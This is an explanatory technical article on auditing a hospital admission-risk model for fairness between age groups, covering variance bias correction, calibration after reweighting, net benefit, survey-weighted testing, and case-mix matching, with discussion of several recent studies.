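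expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the last term removes the bias. Bootstrap intervals need roughly twice that correction, because resampling the test data adds a second round of noise. In a simulation where the model performed equally well on all 100 groups of 50 people, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, while 99.7% of the intervals with the doubled correction did. On US census data, the share of high earners that an income model correctly identified seemed to differ clearly between age groups, the smallest of which had about 15 test records. After the correction, the interval for the variance included zero.

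### Calibration and the decision threshold

A model can find the right share of patients and still give them the wrong probabilities, so the hospital should compare predicted risks with observed admission rates for each age group, both on average and within bands of risk.

This check matters most when the weights depend on the outcome, as in reweighing, because such weights shift the predicted odds. If the hospital knows the shift, it can reverse it, but it should test the result because a penalised or briefly trained model may show only part of the weights' effect. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that a formula for reversing the shift corrected predictions after random undersampling but not after SMOTE, which creates synthetic cases. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes an earlier study in which balancing the outcomes made models overestimate risk, and standard recalibration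 did not fully correct them.

Applying one recalibration to all patients can worsen calibration for one group. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 7% for younger patients, whose true rate is 5%, and correctly predicts 20% for older ones. If three-quarters of patients are younger, the average prediction is 10.25% and the true rate is 8.75%. Multiplying every prediction by 8.75/10.25 corrects the overall average, but it lowers the older patients' average from the correct 20% to 17.1%. The younger patients' average falls to 6.0%, which is still too high. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* reports a similar effect from Platt scaling, which fits one correction to the log-odds of all predictions. Overall calibration improved, but differences in calibration between groups grew. Fitting a separate correction for each group avoids this, provided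 each group has enough cases.

The hospital should then compare the models at the threshold it will actually use. Calling everyone with a risk above t implies that one false alarm costs t/(1 − t) times as much as finding one admission is worth. Net benefit combines the two:

net benefit = (admissions found − t/(1 − t) × false alarms) / number of people

At a threshold of 20%, four false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one admission. The weighted model in the audit table misses 14 more admissions per 10,000 people, so it is the better choice overall only if it also raises at least 55 fewer false alarms. The best threshold may also differ between the models. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025), retraining a model of prolonged opioid use improved its overall performance but shifted the range of thresholds at which it was useful.

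### Weighting the test data

Weighting the test data gives an estimate of how a model would perform in a given population, without changing the model. These weights need not match the training weights, which determine how the model trades off performance between groups. A hospital might give each age group an equal share of the training weight to help older patients, but it should still test the model with population weights if it wants to know the average loss in use. A model trained without weights needs weighted testing just as much. The unweighted model in the audit table misses 22.6% of all admissions in the test data, where 8% of patients are older, but it would miss 25.7% in the population, even though its miss rate within each age group is the same.

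Oh and colleagues varied both kinds of weight in their national survey data on diabetes. The table gives the AUC from cross-validation, in which each model makes predictions for people left out of its training data.

| Training | Unweighted test data | Weighted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.739 | 0.768 |
| Weighted | 0.736 | 0.763 |

In Oh and colleagues' study, weighting the test data raised the AUC by about 0.03, because ranking people by risk was easier in the population than in the sample, which has too many older adults. Weighting the training data made the model very slightly worse. In their other comparison, where weighted training seemed to help, the models were probably tested on people in their training data, since the AUCs were much higher than the cross-validated ones for the same type of model with the same settings. Oh and colleagues advise reporting weighted and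 unweighted results side by side, and prioritizing weighted testing if only one step can use weights.

The hospital should repeat the weighted test for every population it might plausibly serve. Compared with the baseline, the weighted model in the audit table misses 14 more admissions per 10,000 people when 25% are older, 7 more when 40% are, and 2 or 3 more when half are. It misses fewer only if older people make up more than 56% of patients. If no plausible population is that old, the hospital can prefer the baseline on this measure without knowing the exact mix. The calculation assumes that each age group's admission and error rates are the same in every population.

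The weights may also be wrong. *svylearn* (Adetunji and Adetunji, 2026) describes a software package that calculates how far a result could move if every weight were off by up to a chosen factor. The unweighted model misses 25.7% of admissions, and weights off by up to a factor of 1.25 in either direction could move that figure to anywhere from 18% to 35%. The extremes are unlikely because they require the weights to be too high for all the missed patients and too low for all the others, or the reverse.

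Intervals have to account for the weights and any clustering of patients by clinic or district. Adetunji and Adetunji report an earlier experiment in which 95% intervals contained the true loss only 30.2% of the time with naive validation, compared with 95.0% with a weighted procedure that kept clusters together.

### A survey in which weighting widened the gap

Weighted testing can change the results for groups without changing the overall result. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, studied models that predict a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of people whose true answer is in their set. To reach 90% coverage, the method scores how well the model's predictions fit the true answers of people held out of training, then chooses a cut-off score that would have included about 90% of those answers.

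The data came from 4,591 American adults who had rated the effects they expected from AI on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. Rafe and Das split the respondents at random 100 times and measured coverage in 12 groups defined by race and education. For their best model, using survey weights in the test changed overall coverage by only 0.002, to 0.905, but the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups rose from 0.115 to 0.135.

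They conclude that unweighted tests understate disparities, and attribute the larger gap under weighting to weights that give underrepresented groups more influence. That explanation can't be quite right, because the gap compares coverage calculated within each group, so a weight shared by all members of a group cancels out. Only differences in weight between members of the same group can change the gap. Those differences may reveal that the model serves some underrepresented members badly, but they also make each group's estimate noisier, and noise widens this kind of gap.

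Noise was certainly large, since the smallest groups had only about 32 to 45 people in each test. If true coverage were 90% in all 12 groups, samples of these sizes would produce an average gap of roughly 0.12. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over the 100 splits before comparing groups, the range was only 0.056, from 0.867 for Black college graduates to 0.923. The increase of 0.020 also varied between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.027. The study is good evidence that the measured gap can change while overall coverage stays steady, but it is weak evidence that the survey weights revealed a real disparity.

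The gap was larger when each group's separate cut-off was calculated with weights (0.177) than without them (0.147). Some cut-offs were already unstable because they depended on about 32 people, and unequal weights made them less stable.

### Why a perfect model can show a gap

Even an accurately measured gap between groups does not prove that a model serves one of them badly. Suppose patients of any age have either a 2% or a 32% risk of admission, and the model predicts each patient's risk exactly. High-risk patients make up 10% of the younger group and 60% of the older one. The hospital calls every patient whose risk is above 20%.

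| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Need admission | 5% | 20% |
| Admissions missed | 36% | 4% |
| Other patients wrongly flagged | 7% | 51% |
| Average squared error | 0.039 | 0.138 |

No model using the same information could predict better for either group, yet every measure differs widely between the two. The younger group has more missed admissions because more of its admissions come from low-risk patients. The older group has more false alarms because it contains more people whose outcome is uncertain. More records would not close these gaps, and reweighting could close them only by making the predictions wrong.

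Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse this problem for several ways groups can differ. The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases, even with unlimited representative data. They propose a weighted test that separates differences in case mix (how common each kind of patient is) from differences in the relation between features and outcome.

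To test the older group, the hospital gives every test patient, young or old, a weight proportional to the probability that someone with those features is older. The weighted patients then have the older group's case mix. In the example, two thirds of high-risk patients are older, compared with 13% of low-risk ones, so these weights raise the high-risk share of the whole test set from 22.5% to 60%. The average squared error becomes 0.138, the same as the older group's, so the entire difference is due to case mix. Because these weights are probabilities, none can exceed 1, and the result is less likely to depend mostly on a few patients than with weights that divide by a small probability.

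Now suppose that older high-risk patients have a true risk of 42%, while the model still predicts 32%. The older group's error is 0.160, and the matched population's is 0.153. Case mix can't explain this difference of 0.007. The difference understates the problem, because two thirds of the high-risk patients in the matched population are older. Matching only younger patients to the older group's case mix would give a difference of 0.022.

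The same method can match groups on predicted risk or on the outcome instead of on features. Matching on predicted risk tests whether a prediction of 30% corresponds to the same actual risk in both groups. Matching on the outcome explains a gap between groups only in special cases. One is when a disease looks the same in every group but is more common in one, and the model does not use group membership.

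Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to Californian census records, comparing racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. When the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, matching on features explained much of the difference in performance, and including each person's group as an input helped only a little. When it predicted enrolment in public health insurance, matching generally left differences unexplained, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. A hospital that saw the second pattern would have reason to add group membership, or the features it is a proxy for, before trying reweighting.

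A model can be poor even if the difference between groups disappears after matching. If a model ignores age, and older and younger patients with the same features have the same true risk, the difference will disappear however poor the model's predictions are. The method also needs patients from both groups with similar features. If the features reveal a patient's age almost perfectly, the matched population will consist almost entirely of older people, and comparing the older group with itself will show no difference. The results can also be misleading if a patient's chance of entering the records depends on both the outcome and the group. Differences in case mix may themselves result from unfair treatment, such as poorer access to preventive care, so a gap explained by case mix can still have an unfair cause.

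### When to change course

A gap found in an audit may justify immediate intervention or collecting more data first. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) compared two rules on 38 audits of benchmark data. A rule based only on the size of the gap called for intervention in 32 audits. Their own rule, which also considers the width of the interval and the number of cases in the smaller group, recommended immediate intervention in 8 and more data in 20. The right response in each audit is unknown, so these figures show how often the evidence was thin but not how often the rule was correct. In simulations where real bias was very rare, their rule was too cautious. A hospital that suspects a rare but serious harm should therefore not wait for the rule to recommend intervention before acting.

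The training target probably needs to change if it differs from the population the hospital expects to serve and the choice between models depends on the population used in testing. It probably also needs to change if age weights help older patients on average but harm those with low incomes. In that case, the target needs to include income.

Trimming makes sense if results vary widely between training samples and a few records carry much of the weight, as with the ten patients who each had a weight of 20. The hospital can retrain with a cap on the weights and keep the cap if results vary less and no group's performance drops much.

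If reweighting improves predictions for older patients only by making them worse for younger patients, that is a reason to use a more flexible model or to add age as a feature. It is also a reason to do so if an error remains after matching on features but shrinks when the model includes the patient's age.

The hospital needs more data when the interval for a group is too wide to support any decision, or when the pilot indicated a shortage of records. It may need the new records as much for testing as for training.

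The hospital should use the unweighted model if the two models perform about equally well in every group and the test was large enough to detect a difference that matters. It should also use the unweighted model if reweighting narrows the gap mainly because the better-served group does worse, as in the audit table, unless the hospital can defend that loss to the younger patients. It would still weight the test data, because leaving weights out of training does not make the test patients representative.
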